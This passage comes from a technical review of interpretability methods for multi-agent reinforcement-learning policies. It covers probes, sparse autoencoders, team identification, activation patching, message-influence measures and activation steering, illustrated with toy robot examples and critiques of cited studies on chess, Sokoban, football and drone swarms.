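- a feedforward network, which has no memory
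- a recurrent agent trained with only one partner
- a recurrent agent trained with the full range of partners but unable to assign jobs

In tests with eight combinations of partner speeds and ten random seeds, the full agent earned more reward than the feedforward and single-partner agents. Under its direction, partners also spent more time on the job they were faster at. The test cooldowns came from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Since 2 and 3 were also in the training set, some of the test partners may not have been entirely new.

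For the probes, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the three kinds of recurrent agent with 46 partners in every layout, for 20 episodes each. They averaged each of the agent's 128 memory values from the start of the episode to time t, then trained a linear probe on the averages to classify the partner's speed at one of the two jobs. For each partner, they used 16 episodes for training and 4 for testing.

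At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents as they spent time with the partner. It was highest for the full agent, lower for the agent trained with a single partner, and lowest for the agent that couldn't assign jobs. The researchers conclude that partner models form when an agent can influence what its partner does.

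The difference between the agents is better evidence for this than the probes' accuracy. Training with only one partner did not reward an agent for representing how partners differ, yet the probes could still decode the difference from its memory. A slow partner puts fewer ingredients in the pot, and any recurrent network may retain traces of that. Comparing against random numbers cannot rule this out. An untrained recurrent network that received the same observations would have been a better control.

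The probes were also trained and tested on the same 46 partners. A linear classifier with 128 inputs can fit any labelling of 46 tight, well-separated clusters, so the probes may have learned each partner's label separately instead of finding a general direction for speed. Keeping some partners out of the training data would test this, as would giving each partner a random speed label.

The full agent's memory may have been easier to decode for another reason. An agent that assigns jobs will tend to leave its partner on the faster job. A trace of the agent's recent assignments would then reveal which job is faster, even if the agent kept no separate estimate of speed.

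Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether the agent could update its model of its partner. Halfway through 600-step episodes, they swapped a partner that was fast at handling ingredients for one that was fast at serving. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three layouts tested, and the agent moved its new partner mostly to serving. The agent's memory states also shifted towards those from episodes where it had the second kind of partner throughout. An agent that always assigned jobs the same way couldn't have done this, but this agent had practice, since half of its training episodes also included a change of partner.

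In the last experiment, the agent observed only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. The partners handled only ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The recurrent agent trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for the one without memory. Memory and varied partners helped, but soup counts don't show that the agent had a model of its partner.

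*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes a related effect without using probes. Recurrent agents learned to act with two fixed partners whose actions followed repeating cycles from a random starting point. These agents' actions depended on their histories far more than the actions of agents that had trained together. Agents that rely on a shared convention may have little need to infer anything about each other, so partner models are more likely where partners vary in ways that affect what the agent should do.

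### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has labeled. Inspecting individual units is not a good alternative, because a unit seldom corresponds to a single quantity. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, for a robot policy, that a network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several units. Researchers call this superposition.

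A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them 0, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list. *SAEPO* (2026) gives the standard form:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec f + b,

where σ is a function such as ReLU, W_enc and W_dec are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

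L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ, where S(f) is usually the sum of the absolute values in f. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the activations.

For example, suppose b is 0 and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activation (3, 4) from the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

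The investigator names each feature by looking at the situations in which it is most active, and can get the name wrong. In the four situations from robot A's training, an SAE could rebuild the hidden units from just two directions, (2, 0, 0) for the goal and (0, 3, 1) for a teammate together with the lamp. Someone looking at the rollouts might call the second feature "teammate inside" and overlook the lamp. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also cautions against assuming that SAEs will find perfectly separated features in robot policies, because those policies may not form clean, transferable concepts.

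### Sparse autoencoders on reinforcement-learning agents

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE to a single agent in the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines each shape's bucket, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent is told only whether the game accepted each move, so a sensible strategy is to try one rule and switch after a rejection. The trained agent often did this with its weights frozen.

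Tan and colleagues added a third term to the usual loss:

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖².

Here h is the policy's activation, ĥ its reconstruction, z the sparse code and ℓ the policy's scores for its possible actions. G(z) is a linear prediction of those scores from the code, and α was 0.1. The researchers then looked for features that matched the shape or bucket the agent had chosen. They kept a feature for a concept if the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. They measured the results on 10,000 samples that the SAE had not trained on.

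| Concept | Decisions with the concept that activated at least one kept feature | Decisions activating a kept feature that had the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The last column can fall below 80% because features may share their correct cases but not their errors. Suppose five features are all active on the same 8 correct decisions, and each is also active on 2 wrong ones that no other feature shares. Each feature is right 80% of the time, but together they are right on only 8 of 18 decisions, or 44%. The bucket features detected every case but also produced many false alarms.

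The bucket result is also less surprising than it looks, because the bucket is part of the agent's action and the third loss term trains the code to preserve information about actions. One of the more interesting individual features was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right under one rule and wrong under the other. This fits the strategy of testing a rule.

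Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two closely related rules and that their evidence from rollouts is qualitative. They also did not change any features to see whether the agent's strategy changed, nor did they compare the SAE with linear probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at decoding.

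No published study appears to have trained an SAE on the activations of a team that learned together. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a large language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game with negotiation, and passed 900 of its game records through a different language model that already had an SAE. The features therefore describe what the player wrote and can't show how it chose its moves.

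Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less active over training and grouped similar ones into hypotheses, such as a growing tendency to speak as Napoleon. They gave language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Of 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 significantly improved the answers, compared with 9 of 20 based on single features. People benefited less in the user studies, where only some of the SAE hypotheses were useful and some that had seemed interesting were worse than no hypothesis.

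### Identifying teams

Investigators might also use activations to group agents with similar roles or policies, which Poupart and colleagues call "team identification". This requires choosing a way to describe each agent, a measure of distance between descriptions and a clustering method, then checking the groups against known roles.

**Comparing actions.** Action probabilities are the easiest description to work with, because they have the same meaning in every network. Suppose an investigator shows three robots the same two observations and records how likely each robot is to enter the corridor:

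| Robot | First observation | Second observation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The average difference is 0.1 between A and B, 0.75 between A and C, and 0.65 between B and C, so A and B form a group. This comparison groups robots by policy. To group them by role, the investigator would compare what they do in their own rollouts. Two robots with identical networks may play different roles because one starts by the door and the other between the shelves.

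**Comparing activations.** Activations may show differences that don't appear in actions, but the investigator can compare them directly only if the agents share a network. Suppose that robot D has the same policy as A, except that the first two hidden units are swapped. With a teammate inside and the lamp on, A's activations are (1, 3, 1) and D's are (3, 1, 1). The distance between them is 2.83, although the two robots always act alike. Separately trained networks can differ in this way because they started from different random weights, and they can also spread the same information differently over their units.

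One remedy is to align the networks by running both on the same observations, fitting a map from one set of activations to the other and checking the map on new observations. Another is to compare distances within each network. The free corridor and the blocked one are 3.3 apart in both A's activations and D's. However, doubling the values of h2 and halving its outgoing weight would increase the distance in A to 6.2 without changing A's policy.

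K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each agent to the group with the nearest average. The investigator has to choose the number of groups in advance, and k-means will return that many even when all the agents are much the same. The investigator should therefore check that the groups stay stable when the clustering is repeated, and that they match the roles in a team where these are known, such as a StarCraft team with healers and attackers. A further test would be to swap the policies of two agents in the same group and see whether the team does as well as before.

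Selective parameter sharing, which Christianos and colleagues published in 2021, is the tested precedent. Poupart and colleagues cite it as evidence that latent representations can determine which agents should share parameters. But the method is meant to improve training, and good performance shows only that the agents in a group can use the same weights. A person might still see different roles within that group, for instance if two attackers share a network but guard opposite flanks.

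**Mixing weights and SAE features.** Poupart and colleagues did not test their own two proposed sources of groups, QMIX's mixing weights and SAE features. Since the mixing weights are never negative, they suggest non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of weights, W, as a product

W ≈ UV,

where U and V also have no negative entries. Each row of V is a pattern of weights, and each row of U gives the amount of each pattern in one agent's weights. If four agents have the weights (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 1), two patterns are enough: (2, 1, 0) for the first two agents and (0, 0, 1) for the others.

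The weights depend on the state, so the groups could change during a game. Poupart and colleagues suggest tracking these dynamic teams during training. However, the groups may not match how the agents act, and the size of the weights is partly arbitrary. If an agent's values Q_i were doubled and its weights halved, the total and every action would stay the same.

The second proposal is to record how often each SAE feature is active for each agent and then cluster the agents by these profiles. This is simplest when the agents share a network, because one SAE works for all of them. If each agent has its own network and SAE, feature 12 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 12 of another, so the investigator has to align the features before comparing agents.

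## Activation patching: testing which components cause an action

A probe can decode information that never affects the action, as it does with robot A's unit h3. Activation patching tests whether an activation influences the output. The investigator copies an activation from one run of the frozen policy into another, lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the output changes.

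### The procedure

The test needs two matched situations in which the policy acts differently. For robot A, the first can be the free corridor, where y = 2, and the second the corridor with a teammate inside and the lamp on, where y = −5. The investigator runs the policy on both and saves the activations, then runs it on the second situation again, this time overwriting one unit with its value from the first run. The result is the share of the gap between the two scores that the patch restores:

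share = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second).

The gap here is 2 − (−5) = 7.

| Unit | Value copied in | New y | Share restored | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 instead of 1 | −4 | 1/7 | wait |
| h2 | 0 instead of 3 | 1 | 6/7 | enter |
| h3 | 0 instead of 1 | −5 | 0 | wait |

Replacing h2 closes most of the gap and changes the action, while replacing h3 has no effect. The shares add up to 1 because robot A's score is a weighted sum of its hidden units. In deeper networks, one component often affects the output through another, so the shares can add up to more or less than 1.

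*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists other replacement values, including zeros, averages over many inputs and random noise. The advantage of a value from another run is that the unit actually produces it for some observation. For the same reason, Grupen repeated his overwriting test with estimates from normal play.

### What can distort the result

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs, so the result depends on which situations are compared. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered input essentially defines the task under study. If robot A's two situations differ only in the lamp, with the corridor empty in both, patching h2 restores the whole gap and patching h1 restores none of it. If they differ only in the teammate, with the lamp off in both, patching h2 restores 2/3 of the gap and patching h1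 restores 1/3. The original pair changes both the teammate and the lamp, so it can't show which of them h2 responds to.

The result also depends on how the output is measured, as Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* when reviewing earlier work on language models. Suppose that robot A enters with probability 1/(1 + e^−y) instead of following the sign of y. h2 then restores 83% of the gap in probability, about the same as before, but h1's share falls from 14% to 1% because the robot almost never enters at a score of either −5 or −4.

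*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that shares can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If the first situation is an empty corridor with no goal ahead and the lamp off, all three hidden units and y are 0. Copying h2 from that run into the blocked run raises y from −5 to 1, which restores 120% of the gap. Copying h1 instead lowers y to −6, which restores −20%.

Patches often create combinations of activations that no observation produces. In the first test above, the patched network has h2 = 0, which requires an empty corridor, and h3 = 1, which requires a teammate inside. This is not a problem in robot A's network because the score adds up the units. A deeper network might respond to the contradiction in a way unrelated to how it normally decides.

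Backup components can hide a cause. If robot A had a fourth unit, h4, identical to h2, and the score depended on the larger of the two, copying h2 from the free run into the blocked run would change nothing, because h4 would still be 3. Copying both would restore 6/7 of the gap. In the opposite direction, copying either unit alone from the blocked run into the free run would lower y from 2 to −4 and stop the robot. An investigator who patches in only one direction, or only one unit at a time, might wrongly conclude that h2 doesn't matter.

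### A gradient shortcut and its errors

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, instead of running each exact patch separately:

estimated effect = (slope of the output with respect to the activation) × (change in the activation).

For robot A's blocked run, the slopes are 1, −2 and 0, and the changes are 1, −3 and −1. The estimates are therefore 1, 6 and 0, which match the exact effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to combine the two methods, which is to use the estimate to pick promising components and then check them with exact patching.

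The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error from this assumption comes from nonlinear steps after the patched component, not from the component itself. They tested language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The curvature of the path through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

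Their remedy adds a second-order term,

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to it. This takes one additional backward pass. Dividing the size of the term by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score. A score well below 1 means that the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 or above means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

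The error can be large. Copying h2 into the blocked run raises robot A's probability of entering by 0.72, but attribution patching estimates 0.04 because the probability curve is almost flat at y = −5. The reliability score is about 3, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.16. Zhang and Wang also split large changes into several steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one. With five steps, the estimate for robot A is 0.74. In their tests, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

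Their analysis assumes a smooth network, but many policies use ReLU units, which have no second derivative at their bends. In the free corridor, where the gradient misses the lamp's effect, the second-order term is also 0. Splitting the change into five steps recovers −3.2 of the true effect of −4, because the later steps start beyond the bend. Exact patching takes little compute for the small networks common in multi-agent research, so there may be little reason to risk the approximation's errors.

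### From components to circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a circuit is meant to capture how components work together across layers, which describing activations in isolation misses.

Automated circuit discovery finds circuits by repeated patching. ACDC, a widely used method, works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on each connection with the value from the other run, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Removed connections keep their replacement values for the rest of the search.

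To explain why robot A waits, the program would start from the blocked run and take replacements from the free run. With a threshold of 1.5, it removes the connection from h3 to the score, which changes nothing, and the one from h1, which changes the score by 1. The remaining circuit runs from the teammate and lamp inputs through h2 to the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit also includes h1 and its connection from the teammate input. With either threshold, the circuit omits the goal input because it is 1 in both runs, even though it raises the robot's score. A circuit therefore explains the difference between two situations and may leave out much of what the policy does in each.

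Poupart and colleagues suggest using ACDC on simple networks in which the policy and critic share layers, to extract the part that chooses actions.

### Evidence from game-playing networks

The best evidence that these methods work on game-playing policies comes from networks that don't play on a team. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) patched the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally searches future moves, but they studied the network without that search to see whether it had learned to look ahead. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square in one layer at a time.

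They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it didn't. They made a small change to each, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. This was meant to isolate whatever the stronger network did beyond simple pattern matching. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)).

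The important square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the first move and the opponent's reply. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square the researchers had changed, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing a single attention weight that links the second move's square to the first move's square reduced the log odds by over 1.5.

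These puzzles were unusually likely to need look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the solution began with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

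A component can also matter without determining the action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 positions in which the same network favoured the correct move in an intermediate layer but chose another. Patching showed that the later move's square was still unusually influential, so the look-ahead was working. In 63.4% of these positions, the correct move was still ahead after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer changed the decision. Someone who patched only the earlier layers might have expected the network to play the correct move.

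*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested whether the Sokoban agent's plans affect its behaviour over whole episodes. The agent must push boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes to predict where the agent would move and where it would push the boxes. They then built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it plan the long one. This is a causal test, but it adds a learned direction instead of copying an activation from another run.

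| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: learned direction | Random direction | Box takes long route: learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A trial counted only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each column covers 200 levels, but these are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The results for random directions also varied widely between repeats. Even so, the learned directions worked much better in the last layer, which is good evidence that the decoded plans guide the agent's actions.

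In a more recent study, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found that a feature that was easy to read did not drive the action. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe, then made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. Without a patch, their best model played the other board's best move in 10 cases. When they copied in the activations from the other board at layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66.

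The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, and Nagar and Tan conclude that the model selects its move in the late layers. However, they patched only the position where the model gives its answer. At those earlier layers, the activations for the words describing the board may still have carried the information needed to select the move.

In Nagar and Tan's control, activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases, which they take as evidence that the patch carries specific board content. But if layer 25 held the chosen move, activations from an unrelated board should transfer its move about as often as those from a similar one. The last layers may still combine the patched activations with the rest of the prompt, in which case the patch works only when the two boards nearly match.

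A probe on the middle layers identified with perfect accuracy whether X or O was to move. Nagar and Tan took the difference between the average activations for the two players and added multiples of it to the activations at six layers. The model never switched from one player's moves to the other's. Random vectors of the same size did disrupt its output when they were very large, so edits at these layers could affect the model. The direction for whose turn it was did not drive the move by itself. The prompt already contains this information, so the model may have used another copy of it.

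### What researchers have tried on teams

No published study appears to have used activation patching on the hidden layers of policies trained together. Grupen came closest, but he overwrote values in a concept layer he had built into the network. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the neighbours' actions in a policy's input and measures how much the policy's action probabilities change. This tests the influence of a neighbour, not of a component inside the network.

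The situation is similar for teams of language models. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using activation patching to find the components behind harmful group behaviour, but does not test it. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), work on the internal mechanisms of even single language-model agents has been limited to toy environments or static settings.

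If agents share a network, an investigator could copy activations between them, for example to see whether a defender starts to behave like an attacker. If the agents' networks were trained separately, the investigator would first have to align their activations.

### Messages between agents

Messages are the easiest place to start, because a message is an activation that passes from one agent's network into another's. An investigator can replace it without touching anything else. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two properties:

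- positive signalling: an agent's messages are statistically related to its observations or actions
- positive listening: the other agent behaves differently because of a message

Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play simple games in which each agent's payoff depends on both agents' actions, and gave them a channel for messages. In some cases an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. They explain that informative messages can arise as a by-product of the task and the design of the policy. Decoding a message therefore can't establish that agents communicate. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the same point.

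Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions isn't a reliable test of listening either. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 chooses the best response, which depends on payoffs that change every round. Over many rounds, agent 2 may choose each action equally often after each message. The correlation is then 0, even though agent 2 uses every message.

Lowe and colleagues' measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), avoids this by keeping the receiver's observation fixed and trying every possible message. For each state it calculates

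CIC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where p(m) is the probability that the sender chooses message m and p(a, m) is that probability multiplied by the receiver's probability of action a after m. The final score is the average over many states. If robot B sends "clear" or "occupied" with equal probability, and robot A enters with probability 0.9 after "clear" and 0.1 after "occupied", the CIC is 0.53 bits. If A ignores the message, it is 0.

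The formula also gives 0 when the sender always chooses the same message in a given state, even if another message would have changed the receiver's action. This is a problem for frozen policies that always take their top-ranked action. Weighting all messages equally solves this, but may include messages the sender would never send.

The receiver's response can also depend on the situation. Suppose robot A's teammate input t is a message from robot B. When the lamp is on, changing the message from 1 to 0 raises A's score from −5 to −2, and A still waits. When the lamp is off, the same change raises the score from −1 to 2, and A enters. A test that used only the first situation and measured only actions would miss the message's effect on A.

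Lowe and colleagues' definition of listening requires only that at least one message have an effect. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes this as a weak requirement and adds a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive the receiver is to different messages.

### One decision and a whole episode

The simplest form of CIC measures the receiver's next action, but the definition of positive listening covers everything the receiver does afterwards. A patch inside a network can likewise be measured by its effect on the next action or on all later behaviour. The distinction matters because the other robots respond to the altered action, which changes what the patched robot observes next. The Sokoban agent had no teammates to respond, and the chess and tic-tac-toe experiments measured single moves.

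To measure a patch's effect on one decision, an investigator needs only a recorded observation, plus the memory state if the policy is recurrent. They run the policy with and without the patch and compare the action probabilities. To measure the effect on an episode, they have to reset the simulator to the same state, continue with and without the patch, and compare the rewards over many runs.

The same change to one agent's action can raise or lower the team's reward, depending on what the other agents do. In the corridor game, where the team does best if only one robot enters, a patch that makes robot A enter instead of wait raises the reward from 0 to 1 if robot B waits, but lowers it from 1 to −1 if B enters.

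Investigators also need to specify how long the patch lasts. Patching a single step shows the effects of one altered decision, while patching every step shows how the team performs without the component's normal contribution. In a recurrent policy, even a single-step patch can remain in the memory and affect later decisions directly. To separate this effect from the one that passes through the environment, investigators can restore the original memory after the patched action.

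Teammates may also compensate for a patch, much as a backup component does inside a network. Suppose a team normally earns a reward of 10. With robot A patched, the team earns 7 if the other robots repeat their recorded actions and 9 if they are free to respond. The patch alone lowers the reward by 3, and the teammates' responses recover 2. Someone who measured only the reward with teammates free to respond might conclude that the component hardly matters. Replaying recorded actions is informative only for a short time, because the actions soon stop making sense in the changed situation.

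## Steering frozen policies by editing their activations

Steering requires the same access to the policy's activations as activation patching, but uses it to control the agent. The investigator chooses a behaviour and edits the activations of the running policy to produce it, without changing the weights. A successful edit is useful for control, but the investigator may learn little from it about how the unedited policy works.

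### Contrast vectors

The simplest edit uses a contrast vector, the average activation in situations with a behaviour minus the average in situations without it:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).

While the policy runs, the investigator replaces h with h + αv at every step. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the policy away from the behaviour.

Robot A's hidden units are (2, 0, 0) in the free corridor, where it enters, and (1, 3, 1) with a teammate inside and the lamp on, where it waits. The contrast vector for waiting is therefore (−1, 3, 1). Adding α times this vector in the free corridor gives hidden units of (2 − α, 3α, α) and a score of

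y = (2 − α) − 2 × 3α = 2 − 7α.

The robot starts to wait when α reaches 2/7, or about 0.29. With α = 1, the edit exactly reproduces the activations from the blocked corridor, as patching the whole layer would.

This works, but it doesn't explain much. The vector contains a 1 for the unused unit h3 and, like the patching test on the same two situations, can't separate the teammate from the lamp. It also lowers the score by 7α whatever the robot observes. Robot A normally enters only when the corridor is free, so with α at 2/7 or more it never enters. A test of steering should therefore include a random vector of the same size and check whether the agent can still do its job.

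### A maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a single agent, an existing network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

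About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activations followed the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to 5.5, the agent often walked towards the matching location in the maze. This didn't work for every location, and putting real cheese in the target location worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese through channels they hadn't found.

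They also built a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations on a maze with the cheese and subtracting its activations on the same maze without it, both with the agent at its starting square. Subtracting the vector at that square gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so testing whether the same vector worked at other squares was more demanding.

The researchers tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner divide. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a second vector, built by extending the maze upwards in the top-right corner, drew the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An investigator who tried only adding or only subtracting the vectors could have concluded that one of them did nothing.

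### When the contrast is empty

The cheese vector comes from comparing two observations. Investigators may instead want to compare two outcomes, such as episodes where an agent took the upper route and episodes where it took the lower one. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows why this second comparison can fail for a policy without memory.

Suppose robot A chooses at random whether to enter or wait when the corridor is free. Its hidden units are (2, 0, 0) in both cases, so the contrast at the moment of the decision is zero. Averaging over whole episodes gives a nonzero vector, but this reflects where the robot ended up rather than what made it go there. With a recurrent policy, the contrast at the decision may be nonzero because the robot's memory may already differ between the two cases.

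Their alternative, policy gradient steering (PGS), rewards the wanted behaviour in a small set of recorded episodes and computes

v = average of (G_t − b) × ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t).

Here G_t is the total discounted reward for the behaviour from step t onwards, and b is a baseline such as the average return. The gradient is the change in the activations that would make the chosen action more likely. The vector therefore shifts the activations to make an action more likely when G_t is above b and less likely when it is below.

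If robot A enters with probability 1/(1 + e^−y) and the investigator rewards waiting, the vector points along (−1, 2, 0). Unlike the contrast vector, it does not change h3.

Poupart and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two routes to a goal. The unsteered policy took the upper route 43% of the time. Steering with a contrast vector built from 20 episodes gave 41%, while steering with PGS gave 82%. Training the weights further, with the same preference as the reward, gave 86%.

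### Steering a football team

Poupart and colleagues then applied PGS to four frozen team policies for a football simulator. The main test used a team that presses its opponents hard but rarely passes. The researchers rewarded completed passes and scaled the methods so that each changed the team's action probabilities by about the same amount.

| Change to the team | Passes attempted per match | Passes completed | Goal difference |
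|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| PGS vector | 64.0 | 29.8 | −0.4 |
| LoRA, a small trained adjustment to the weights | 56.4 | 32.0 | −0.4 |
| Further training of all the weights | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

The comparison with the random vector shows that the effect depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size. The PGS vector made the team pass more often, but the completion rate stayed at about 47%. Results varied a lot between matches, with a standard deviation of 16 completed passes for PGS, and the extra passing brought no clear benefit in goals.

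Steering for other aims and other teams gave mixed results. A vector meant to increase passing, built from the matches of a team that plays down the wings, reduced that team's completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2 per match. An attacking team steered towards more shots took 15.2 instead of 23.6, although shots varied so much over five matches that this could be chance. No team clearly won the ball back more often when steered to do so. Poupart and colleagues suggest this is hard because regaining the ball is a team event, and the method has to work out which agents' actions deserve the credit.

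### Replacing activations before a collision

Activations can also be left unedited until the agents are in trouble. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method of that name (LAE) to a policy that flies small four-rotor drones. The drones run copies of one network, trained with IPPO. Each drone observes its own state and goal, its two nearest neighbours and a 3 × 3 grid of distances to obstacles. An intermediate layer of 30 numbers combines this information, with separate parts for the drone itself, its neighbours and the obstacles.

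LAE adds two small networks:

- **A classifier** reads the 30 activations at each step and labels them safe or unsafe. In its training data, "unsafe" meant that a collision followed within 250 steps. Its accuracy was about 98%.
- **An editor** takes over after three unsafe readings in a row. It has learned, only from flights that ended in collisions, to predict the activations ten steps later. LAE puts this prediction in place of the current activations for neighbours and obstacles.

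The edit therefore gives the later layers activations that normally occur closer to a crash. Das and colleagues expected this to make the drone avoid obstacles earlier, using the avoidance skills it already had.

LAE was tested with eight simulated drones in a 10-metre cube, in 2,600 arrangements where the unedited policy had at least one collision. The simulator's randomness was removed so that, without the edits, each arrangement would play out the same way every time.

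| Replacement for unsafe activations | Collisions | Runs without a collision | Robots reaching their goals without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Most similar recorded activation from before a crash | 2,678 | 1,307 | 61% |
| Edited sparse autoencoder features | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
| Predicted activation (LAE) | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |

Collisions fell by 90%, but the share of robots that arrived safely rose by only six percentage points. With LAE, 84% of the runs had no collisions, so at least about a fifth of all robots must have avoided collisions but still missed their goals. The results don't show how many did this without the edits.

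The choice of arrangements also favours any edit, because the unedited policy had crashed in every one, and almost any change of course might avoid the crash. Das and colleagues didn't test random edits. However, they found similar improvements when they restored the noise and ran each arrangement ten times, so that the unedited policy wouldn't necessarily repeat its original crash.

The method performed very badly when the edit also covered the drone's own part of the layer (67,951 collisions) or when it predicted 30 steps ahead instead of ten (60,547 collisions), so it works only within narrow limits. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 2,600 arrangements, so the main result is probably somewhat optimistic.

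Both networks ran on board real Crazyflie drones and added less than a millisecond per step. In one crossing with four drones, the unedited policy flew one into an obstacle, and in another it crashed three. With LAE, all four drones reached their goals in both crossings. Das and colleagues present these as example flights and don't report the number of trials or a collision rate, so the flights show that the method can run on a small drone but not how much it improves safety.

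### A controller that edits sparse features

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's next method, CLAE, which learns when and how to edit activations. The group used the same drone policy and layer as before. CLAE has three stages.

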